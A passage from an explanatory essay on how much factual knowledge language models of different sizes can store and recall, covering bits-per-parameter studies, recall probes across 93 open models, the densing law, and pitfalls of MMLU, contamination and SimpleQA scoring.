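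Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of details. The model's average uncertainty is $p_1$ for the names and $p_2$ for the details, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them. A model that gives the correct details a probability of 1 has $p_2 = 0$ and counts as storing all 47.6 bits per person. A model that gives every possible set of details the same probability has $p_2 = \ln S_0$ and counts as storing none of those bits.

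The best model at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. The number and width of the layers made no difference. When the facts required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them.

A model needed 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. Wikipedia alone may state the capital of the United States 1,000 times, while a minor composer's birthplace may appear only a few times in all the training data.

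Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the models could use what they had stored. They fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The models answered almost as accurately as they completed the original sentences, except at the limit of their capacity, where accuracy was lower by a factor of 1.2.

Several changes to the model or its training lowered the figure.

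| Change | Effect on bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 100 exposures instead of 1,000 | from 2 to 1 |
| Llama or Mistral design instead of GPT-2, at 100 exposures | up to 1.3 times lower |
| Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training | almost none |
| Rounding each parameter to 4 bits after training | from 2 to 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts, at 1,000 exposures | 1.3 times lower |
| Junk making up seven eighths of the training text, at 100 exposures | 20 times lower |

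The last row matters most for real models, which learn largely from web pages. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. The models learned practically nothing about these people, but the extra text greatly slowed their learning of the useful facts. Even with 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, they stored less than with 100 exposures and no junk, by a factor of 1.3. Highly repetitive junk did no harm, and putting a special marker before every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore store very different amounts of knowledge, depending on how their developers select and label the training text.

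In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure using random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. With a model that has memorised a string, one can describe the string in far fewer bits, and the saving is the amount memorised. As the number of strings grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. The models were small, with at most 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision didn't go into storage.

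The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is probably due partly to the training data. Every token in a random string counts as stored information, but a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, which the 2-bit figure doesn't count. For facts expressed in ordinary language, 2 bits is the more relevant figure.

A recent experiment seemed to show that models can hold many more facts than earlier studies had suggested. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that those studies trained their models too briefly and tuned the training too little. They gave their own models up to 40,000 exposures to random three-part facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), and looked for the narrowest model that got every fact right. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which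 would let a slightly wider model hold far more.

But in these experiments every entity had its own row in a table of parameters, and the table grew in proportion to the number of facts. With 49,920 facts, it contained 99 percent of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted the table too, their six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. They also tried 9,216 facts about only 96 entities and 96 relations, which made the table much smaller. The smallest model that learned these facts stored about 1.8 bits per parameter, if it had a single layer as in the main experiments. The evidence for a much higher ceiling is therefore weak, though all these facts were artificial and the models were tiny.

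### What the ceiling allows

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold at most

$$\frac{7 \times 10^9 \times 2}{8} = 1.75 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.75 gigabytes of facts. A model with 70 billion parameters can hold 17.5 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter the figures would be about 3.2 and 31.5 gigabytes, still ten times as much for the larger model.

A defender of parity claims could argue that the small model's 1.75 gigabytes is plenty. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this is more than enough to hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, and they ask whether a well-trained 10-billion-parameter model could know as much as GPT-4. If they are right, a small model has room for nearly everything an ordinary user would ask about.

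Their estimate is only a guess, however. They put Wikipedia and the textbooks at 20.5 billion words and assume that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 0.7 bits per word. Their own sample biography has 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that rate the 20.5 billion words would contain 18 billion bits, more than a 7-billion-parameter model can hold. Real prose repeats itself and is often less dense than a biography, so the guess may still be right. But Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. (Basareh and colleagues think that figure is too high, because the training behind it was too short.)

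A real model also has to fit grammar, code and reasoning into the same parameters, and it is trained on far more text than it can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold only 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in 2,000 of that text. The models they trained on ordinary web text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace them with patterns that apply to many passages.

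A large model does not necessarily hold more facts than a small one. If a model with 70 billion parameters stored only 0.2 bits in each, it would hold no more than a 7-billion-parameter model at its ceiling. The junk experiment shows that storage can fall that low. Falcon-Instruct, which scored below Zephyr on MMLU, had room for 10 gigabytes of facts and evidently used it poorly. But poor training text would also keep a small model far below its ceiling. To equal a model ten times as large, the small one has to store ten times as much per parameter, so its developer must have trained it much better.

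Capacity limits alone could disprove the claim that a small model knows as much as a large one only if someone showed that the large model holds more facts than the small one can. Nobody has counted all the facts in a real model, so the next best evidence comes from testing many models of known size on a sample of questions.

### Recall in 93 open models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has the largest such sample, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The questions are "incompressible" in that a model can't use reasoning to work out a fact it hasn't stored, such as a founding year. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata and ask, for instance, when a certain museum or bridge opened. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field, along with a paper, system,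 institution or co-author connected with that person's work. Li wrote or added the remaining 97 to balance the easier tiers.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers according to which of six models of increasing size could answer them. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, answers it correctly but Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't. The last tier contains questions that all six models got wrong. A judge model compares each answer with the key, and the final score is the average of the seven tiers' percentages.

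Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159 \times \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + \text{constant}$$

A model ten times as large therefore scored 15.9 percentage points higher. The line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.91$). For a twentyfold difference in size, like the one in Google's announcement of Gemma 4, the expected gap is about 21 points.

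The size of the gap depends greatly on how obscure the facts are.

| Tier | Gain for each tenfold increase in size, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 (best-known facts) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Nearly all models know the facts in the first tier, and hardly any know those in the last, so models differ most on the tiers in between. A comparison that used only famous facts, or only extremely obscure ones, could make a small model seem to know almost as much as a large one.

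Some of the close fit comes from how Li built the test. The tiers consist of questions that a larger model answered and a smaller one didn't, and Li discarded the roughly 15 percent of candidates where a smaller model succeeded and a larger one failed. A test made this way will follow size more closely than a random sample of facts would. The fit was almost as good when Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, but that check used the same selected questions. Li also excluded from the fit some models that refused to answer very often or that post-training had damaged.

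The results fit the laboratory finding that storage depends on how often a model sees a fact. For the 78 Wikidata questions where Li had view counts for the subject's English Wikipedia page, the logarithm of those views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. A famous subject isn't enough if the particular fact is rarely repeated. Any text about a famous bridge contains its name, for example, but few mention the year it opened. When the subject was prominent, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent of the time. For obscure subjects, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

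A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. Its developer may therefore report two sizes, the total number of parameters and the much smaller number active for each token. Among 41 such models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters for only 41 percent.

Active parameters varied less from model to model, which lowers their $R^2$ for statistical reasons. The contrast may therefore be smaller than it looks, but it agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which a model with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time and still stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total. A model advertised by its active parameters can therefore hold far more facts than an ordinary model of that size.

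### How often a small model could match a large one

Individual models can score much higher or lower than is typical for their size. Nemotron-70B, from the chip company Nvidia, scored like a typical model with 490 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a typical model with 18 billion, probably because it often refused to answer.

Li's margin of error gives a rough idea of how often such deviations could make up for a difference in size. About 90 percent of models score within about 8 points of the line, which is equivalent to a 3.2-fold difference in size in either direction. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, the gap between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A model would then match one twice its size about 24 percent of the time and one ten times its size about 1 percent of the time.

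This is a starting estimate for a random pair of models. A small model is more likely to know as many facts as a large one if its company trained it unusually well, or if the large one is old and poorly trained. But when the large model is ten times the size, it is still unlikely at the outset that the two know equally many facts, and an equal chat score would have to be strong evidence to change that.

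Refusals are the biggest problem in interpreting these scores, because Li counts them as wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 percent of the questions and the newer one 85 percent. If the 21.5-point drop were a real loss of knowledge, it would correspond to a model about 22 times smaller. It is much more likely that Sonnet 4 was less willing to answer, though the scores aren't proof that it still knew the facts.

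Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its score. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, more than a tenfold increase in size usually adds, even though its parameters held the same facts both times. Before attributing a gap in recall to size, one has to make sure that both models were equally willing to answer and had the same opportunity to reason.

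### The error in the first version

Li published the first version in April 2026, after about four days of work in which AI agents wrote the code and the paper. It attracted attention because Li had also used the line in reverse, to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters.

Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised version, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. First, the scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the harder tiers. According to the paper, negative scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero, which improved the small models' scores and changed the slope of the line. Second, many questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Some asked about a researcher who shares a name with others. The two researchers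 removed 131 questions.

Together, the two corrections lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Removing the undisclosed floor also worsened the line's fit to the open models, lowering $R^2$ from 0.917 to 0.815.

Li accepted the criticism and conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. It also drops 89 questions that an automatic check flagged as faulty, and gives ranges instead of single figures. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

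Such estimates are fragile because they turn a small difference in accuracy into a large difference in size. To estimate a model's size from its accuracy $A$, Li solves the equation of the line for the number of parameters:

$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A - \beta)/0.159}$$

where $\beta$ is the constant in that equation. One more percentage point raises the estimate by 16 percent, and ten more points quadruple it. Refusals have the same effect in the other direction. The estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, without extended reasoning, go from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and finally 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. Above 1 trillion parameters there is the further difficulty that very few open models are large enough to check the line against.

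The open models' recall scores still rose with the logarithm of their size under every scoring rule that Li or the critics tried. This relationship is what matters for claims that a small model knows as much as a large one, because anyone comparing two open models already knows their sizes and can see how many questions each one answers.

### The densing law

The most serious argument that size no longer matters much comes from the speed at which small models have improved. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare each model with a series of reference models that they trained themselves. They define a model's capability density as

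$$\rho = \frac{f^{-1}(S)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the model's number of parameters and $S$ is its test score. The function $f$ gives a reference model's expected score from its size, so $f^{-1}(S)$ is the size a reference model would need to score $S$. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 found a doubling time of 3.5 months across 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, a new model would match one ten times its size released less than a year earlier.

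Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase in density largely to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They assume only 1 trillion tokens for the reference models, so part of the increase comes from longer training. They also warn that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

The choice of tests is the main limitation for judging knowledge. The five tests were a collection of logic problems, a mathematics test, two coding tests and MMLU, which is the only one mainly about knowledge and still requires some reasoning. A small model can learn a general method for solving equations and apply it to any number of problems, but it can't work out one museum's founding year from another's.

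If the densing law applied to recall, models would also soon reach the storage limit. Models that stored 0.1 bits per parameter would reach 2 bits after a little over four doublings, or about 15 months.

Li tested whether recall had in fact followed the law. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the test was to fit

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

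where $\beta_2$ is the monthly gain in accuracy at a fixed size. A doubling of effective size every 3.5 months would mean a gain of 1.29 points a month. The actual estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

The result rules out the densing law's rate for these facts, but it doesn't prove there was no progress. At the upper end of the interval, a model would gain 4 points a year, about as much as from an 84 percent increase in size. Under the densing law, its effective size would grow almost elevenfold in a year. The critics of the first version, who controlled for developer and model family, also found a trend close to zero.

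If newer open models decline to answer more often, their scores will underestimate how many facts they have stored, which could hide some progress. Li found that neither reasoning before the answer nor mixture-of-experts designs explained the flat trend, but those checks don't rule out an effect from refusals.

Li goes too far in calling the result a "falsification" of the densing law. Xiao and colleagues measured mostly reasoning and coding, and small models have caught up quickly on such tests. The result shows only that the law doesn't extend to obscure facts, such as the founding dates of small museums. The storage limit alone doesn't explain why, since most models are probably well below it. Perhaps developers have instead focused on skills that users will pay for.

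Li also compared how closely scores on four common tests follow model size and how fast they rise at a fixed size. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA. Li used the scores that the developers published. Each test covers a different set of models, so the last column gives the $R^2$ of Li's own questions on the same models.

| Test | Models | Change at fixed size, points per month | $R^2$ with the logarithm of size | $R^2$ of Li's questions, same models |
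|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 | 0.904 | 0.991 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 | 0.705 | 0.886 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 | 0.689 | 0.900 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 | 0.520 | 0.903 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less closely its scores follow model size and the faster they rise. SimpleQA is the most useful comparison because nobody chose its questions to separate large models from small ones in Li's sample. Its result suggests that the strong link between size and recall isn't just due to how Li selected questions.

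But the SimpleQA row is based on only ten models. The 95 percent interval for its $R^2$, calculated with the Fisher transformation, runs from about 0.64 to 0.98, which includes the values for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Developers also publish SimpleQA scores mostly for their larger models. With ten models and two explanatory variables, the flat trend is even less certain than the link with size.

The MMLU row affects many parity claims. Models of the same size gained 0.58 points a month on MMLU, or about 7 points a year, while their recall of obscure facts hardly changed. On GPQA Diamond, they gained about 24 points a year. A new small model can therefore tie with a two-year-old large one on these tests and still recall far fewer obscure facts.

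## Exams and short-answer tests scored against an answer key

MMLU and SimpleQA both have answer keys, yet models of a given size have improved quickly on MMLU and, as far as Li's small sample shows, hardly at all on SimpleQA. An answer key keeps taste out of the score, because a program checks only whether the model picked the right option, and a friendly tone doesn't change the result. But the model gets the same point whether it remembered the fact, worked out the answer, ruled out the other options or guessed.

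Short-answer tests leave less room for guessing because the model has to produce the name, date or number itself. Their main difficulty is that the designers have to decide how many points to give when a model declines to answer.

### What the exams ask

MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to professional psychology. Some evaluators don't have the model write anything, and count the option to which it gives the highest probability as its answer. Others let the model write and use a program to extract the answer, so formatting can affect the score. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) used a set of public test programs from OpenAI that accepts answers only in a strict format. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.3 percent on a mathematics test with these programs, while Meta had reported 77 percent. Abdin and colleagues suspect that the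 strict format caused the difference.

MMLU-Pro has 12,000 harder questions in 14 subject areas, with ten options instead of four. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest 198 of them. According to the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, experts with doctorates answer 65 percent of GPQA questions correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answer only 34 percent correctly, even with web access. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the outsiders gained very little from web access. Answering these questions evidently requires an understanding of the field and some reasoning, not just a fact that anyone can look up.

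Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was the best-known place to compare open models' exam scores. It ran the same tests on thousands of models between 2023 and 2025. Its first version included MMLU and TruthfulQA, and the Zephyr team used its tests to compare Zephyr with Llama. In 2024, Hugging Face switched to harder tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

These tests, too, have since become too easy for the top models. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its general capability index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026. That article describes MMLU-Pro as a test of general knowledge, while Artificial Analysis emphasises its "deeper reasoning requirements". Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA Diamond a scientific reasoning test when announcing its removal.

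Whether an exam tests knowledge or reasoning depends on its questions. One multiple-choice question in MMLU gives two statements about groups, a kind of structure in algebra, and asks whether each is true. The first is that every group of order 42 has a normal subgroup of order 7, and the second is that every such group has one of order 8.

A model can work out the answer without having seen either statement before. The order of a subgroup divides the order of the group, and 8 doesn't divide 42, so the statement about order 8 is false. That leaves two options, and a standard theorem on subgroups shows that the statement about order 7 is true. A few general rules are enough to answer this question and many like it. Questions on US history, another MMLU subject, depend much more on whether the model has stored particular facts.

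### Guessing and elimination

A model can also improve its chances on the group question without knowing the answer. With no knowledge, it would guess right 25 percent of the time. If it knew only the rule about divisors, it could rule out two options and guess right half the time.

There is a standard correction for pure guessing. Suppose a model knows a share $\kappa$ of the answers and picks at random among $k$ options for the rest. Its expected score is

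$$p = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{k}$$

and solving for $\kappa$ gives

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Zephyr scored about 61 percent on MMLU and Llama-2-Chat-70B about 70 percent. Each question has four options, so correcting for guessing gives (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75, or 48 percent, for Zephyr and (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 percent, for Llama. The gap grows from 9 points to 12 because the model that knows less has more questions left to guess on. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard applied the same kind of correction, so that random guessing earned a score of zero. With ten options, as on MMLU-Pro, guessing raises scores much less, and a score of 70 percent falls only to 67 after correction.

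This correction doesn't account for ruling out wrong options. If a model can always narrow the questions it can't answer down to two plausible options, 1/2 replaces 1/k in the formula. The same two MMLU scores would then mean that Zephyr knew 22 percent of the answers and Llama 40 percent, nearly twice as many. Ruling out an option often takes some knowledge, but of a different fact from the one being tested.

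Nobody knows how many options a real model can rule out, and the number surely varies from question to question. The correction can also subtract too much, because a model that falls for a popular misconception does worse than chance on the questions it doesn't know. The corrected scores are therefore only rough estimates, but they are useful for showing that a model can answer 61 percent of the questions correctly without knowing 61 percent of the answers.

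Some newer tests try to prevent models from scoring well by guessing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests stored facts with questions that need a short answer, such as a name or number, because a model can guess a yes or no. Artificial Analysis now runs one multiple-choice test that lets a model decline to answer, and another that checks whether it keeps the same answer when the options are reordered or reworded. A model that is only guessing will often fail the second test.

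### When the questions are in the training data

Exam questions circulate on the web and can end up in a model's training text. Developers usually check for this contamination by searching the training text for strings that match the questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI counted a 50-character match as contamination. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that simple rewording gets past these searches.

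Researchers used a strong language model to rephrase MMLU's test questions. If a string search still matched a new version to the original, they had the question rephrased again. They then trained two Llama 2 models on the rephrased questions for 16 passes and tested both on the originals.

| Percentage correct on MMLU | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.3 | 54.8 |
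| After training on rephrased questions with the original options | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| After training on rephrased questions and options | 82.0 | 85.9 |

The 13-billion-parameter model now scored about as high as GPT-4. The smaller model had been 9.5 points behind the larger one, but the gap was 1.4 points after training with the original options. The larger model also scored 80.9 percent on the English test after training on questions and options translated into Chinese.

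Both models did better when they had seen the original options, so they had probably learned to recognise the exact wording of some right answers. But they had also learned the content of many questions, or the fully rephrased and translated versions wouldn't have helped so much. The models arguably did know the answers to those questions, but an exam covers only a sample of a subject. A model that gets 90 percent of the medical questions right will normally also know a lot of medicine that isn't on the exam, but that no longer follows if it has practised on the exam questions themselves.

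Accidental contamination is usually much milder than 16 rounds of training on the whole exam. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by the developers of Llama 2, who found that over 10 percent of MMLU's test questions were highly contaminated. A model that would otherwise get 60 percent right would score 64 percent if it had memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions (0.9 × 60 + 10). Four extra points can easily change a ranking, but they aren't enough to raise a weak model to GPT-4's score.

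Small models may be especially likely to have trained on test questions, because developers often train them on text written by larger models. Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5, contained rephrased versions of 12.8 percent of the problems in the coding test HumanEval. GPT-3.5 may have reproduced problems it had seen in its own training, so this could have happened without anyone cheating.

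The best protection against contamination is a test that didn't exist, or wasn't public, when the developer collected the training data. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had gathered all their data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, so contamination probably doesn't explain its good results in mathematics. It could still have raised Phi-4's MMLU score. Abdin and colleagues removed overlaps with test sets from the training data, but they note that tests like MMLU often take their questions from the web. In the current Artificial Analysis index (2026), 60 percent of the score comes from questions that are private or have unpublished answers.

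### High exam scores and poor recall in the Phi models

Even without contamination, a small model can do well on exams while recalling few facts. Microsoft designed its Phi models with this trade-off in mind. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-3-mini's overall performance as rivalling that of GPT-3.5 and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B. On MT-Bench, phi-3-mini scored 8.38 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.35. Their MMLU scores were also close, but phi-3-mini scored well below GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

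| Model | Parameters | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 61.7 | 75.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45 billion | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 71.4 | 85.8 |

Mistral 7B, the base model for Zephyr, has the lowest MMLU score in the table but scores higher than all three Phi models on TriviaQA. Phi-3-small is nearly twice the size of phi-3-mini and scores 7 points higher on MMLU, but 6 points lower on TriviaQA. The prompts for both tests included five worked examples, so unfamiliarity with the format probably explains little of these differences.

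The developers of phi-3-mini filtered its training text to keep pages that might improve reasoning. They removed, for example, the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day. They write that such a page could help a very large model, but for a small one they wanted "to leave more model capacity for 'reasoning'". They also acknowledge that the model doesn't have the capacity to store much factual knowledge.

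Phi-4 has the same number of parameters as phi-3-medium, and most of its training data is text generated by language models. It scored 84.8 on MMLU, compared with 77.9 for phi-3-medium in the same evaluation. On GPQA it scored 56.1, compared with 31.2 for phi-3-medium, and beat GPT-4o, its much larger teacher model. On SimpleQA, however, it scored only 3.0, compared with 7.6 for phi-3-medium.

Phi-4 may have scored lower on SimpleQA partly because it declined to answer more often. Comparing the base models is safer, because they haven't been trained to decline and the TriviaQA prompts included worked examples. After the main stage of pretraining, Phi-4's base model was 3.0 points ahead of phi-3-medium's on MMLU and 10.3 points ahead on MMLU-Pro, but 0.7 points behind on TriviaQA. Microsoft had therefore made a model of the same size that did much better on exams but recalled no more trivia.

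Later reports on Phi models contain similar warnings. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the model is too small to remember some specific facts, such as Olympic results. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) cautions that its model can produce wrong or outdated information that sounds plausible. The developers were promoting these models, so their admissions are more credible than a competitor's criticism.

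### SimpleQA and the choice to abstain

TriviaQA and the test Gudibande and colleagues used, Natural Questions, have become too easy for the best models. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder test of recall. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each question had to have a single short answer that wouldn't change over time. One example is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if the two answers agreed.

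A ChatGPT model compares each response with the key and marks it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The proportions vary greatly between developers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |

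The F-score combines two percentages, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. With $C$ correct answers and $A$ attempts on $N$ questions, it works out to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

An extra attempt that has a probability $q$ of being right adds $2q$ to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. It therefore raises the score whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40 percent gains from any guess that has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and they suggest an alternative in which a wrong answer costs $r$ points. A guess then pays off only if

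$$q > \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90 percent sure.

Penalties for wrong answers make sense for a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer. They are less suitable for measuring how much a model knows, because a model may decline a question it could have answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent of the questions correctly and left 35 percent unanswered, so it was right on 44.5 percent of those it attempted. Its total would also have been 44.5 percent if it had done equally well on the rest, but it would probably have done worse, since it presumably declined the questions it was least sure about. A reasonable range for its total is therefore 29 to 44 percent. GPT-4o's 38.2 percent is within that range, so these results can't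 show which of the two knew more.

Scoring only the questions a model attempts can make a small model look closer to a large one than it is. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 attempted 94.6 percent of the questions in its version of the test, while GPT-5 Mini attempted 40.4 percent. GPT-5 answered 50.9 percent of all questions correctly and GPT-5 Mini 17.3 percent. Among attempted questions, the figures were 53.8 and 42.8 percent. The gap is narrower on this second measure because the small model attempted the questions it was most likely to get right.

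A fair comparison of knowledge therefore requires telling both models to give their best guess on every question. If one still declines to answer some questions, its score should be reported as a range instead of a single number. Guessing inflates scores much less on a short-answer test than on a four-option exam, because a model is unlikely to guess a name like Michio Sugeno by chance.

### Wrong keys, unreliable graders and selected questions

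An answer key can be wrong, or a question can have more than one right answer. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3 percent were faulty. For example, reputable sources give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A 3 percent fault rate hardly matters if two models are 30 points apart, but it could matter if they are nearly tied.

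Haas and colleagues at Google found that 119 SimpleQA questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that happened to have trained on a list of those dates would gain up to 2.7 percentage points. They removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources, and questions based on websites that had restricted the use of their text for AI training. They also balanced the topics and types of answer. Their version, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions.

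The original instructions required a number to match the answer key to the last significant figure. The new ones accept any number within a given range, such as 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. Adding such ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 percent, though the model's answers were no better than before.

The cleaned test was easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again. They removed questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly, and when choosing among similar questions they preferred ones that all three had got wrong. This probably disadvantaged those three models and their close relatives. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the original, and the next generation of Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's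 o4-mini, which played no part in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher. (Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.)

The original SimpleQA has the same weakness. Its trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and most of those answers came from versions of GPT-4. The rule removes many questions that a large model can answer and a small one can't, so it can make the gap between them look smaller. For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini's score of 8.6 percent isn't an estimate of how many everyday facts it can recall. Late in the collection of questions, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four models with GPT-3.5 to include some slightly easier questions that would distinguish between small models.

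Grading is easier here than in a chat benchmark because the grader has the answer key. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. To find the difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the same grader mark each response ten times and read those whose marks varied most. The grader was inconsistent about approximate numbers, extra details and hedged answers. They then instructed it to ignore anything beyond the direct answer. If a model lists several candidates without settling on one, the grader must count the question as not attempted, so a model can't score by naming every possibility.

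Search also has to be off. Models with tools get almost everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so a score published without search settings is of little use for comparing the knowledge stored in models' weights.

### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA's questions resemble trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead tests facts that matter at work, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question in the test asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

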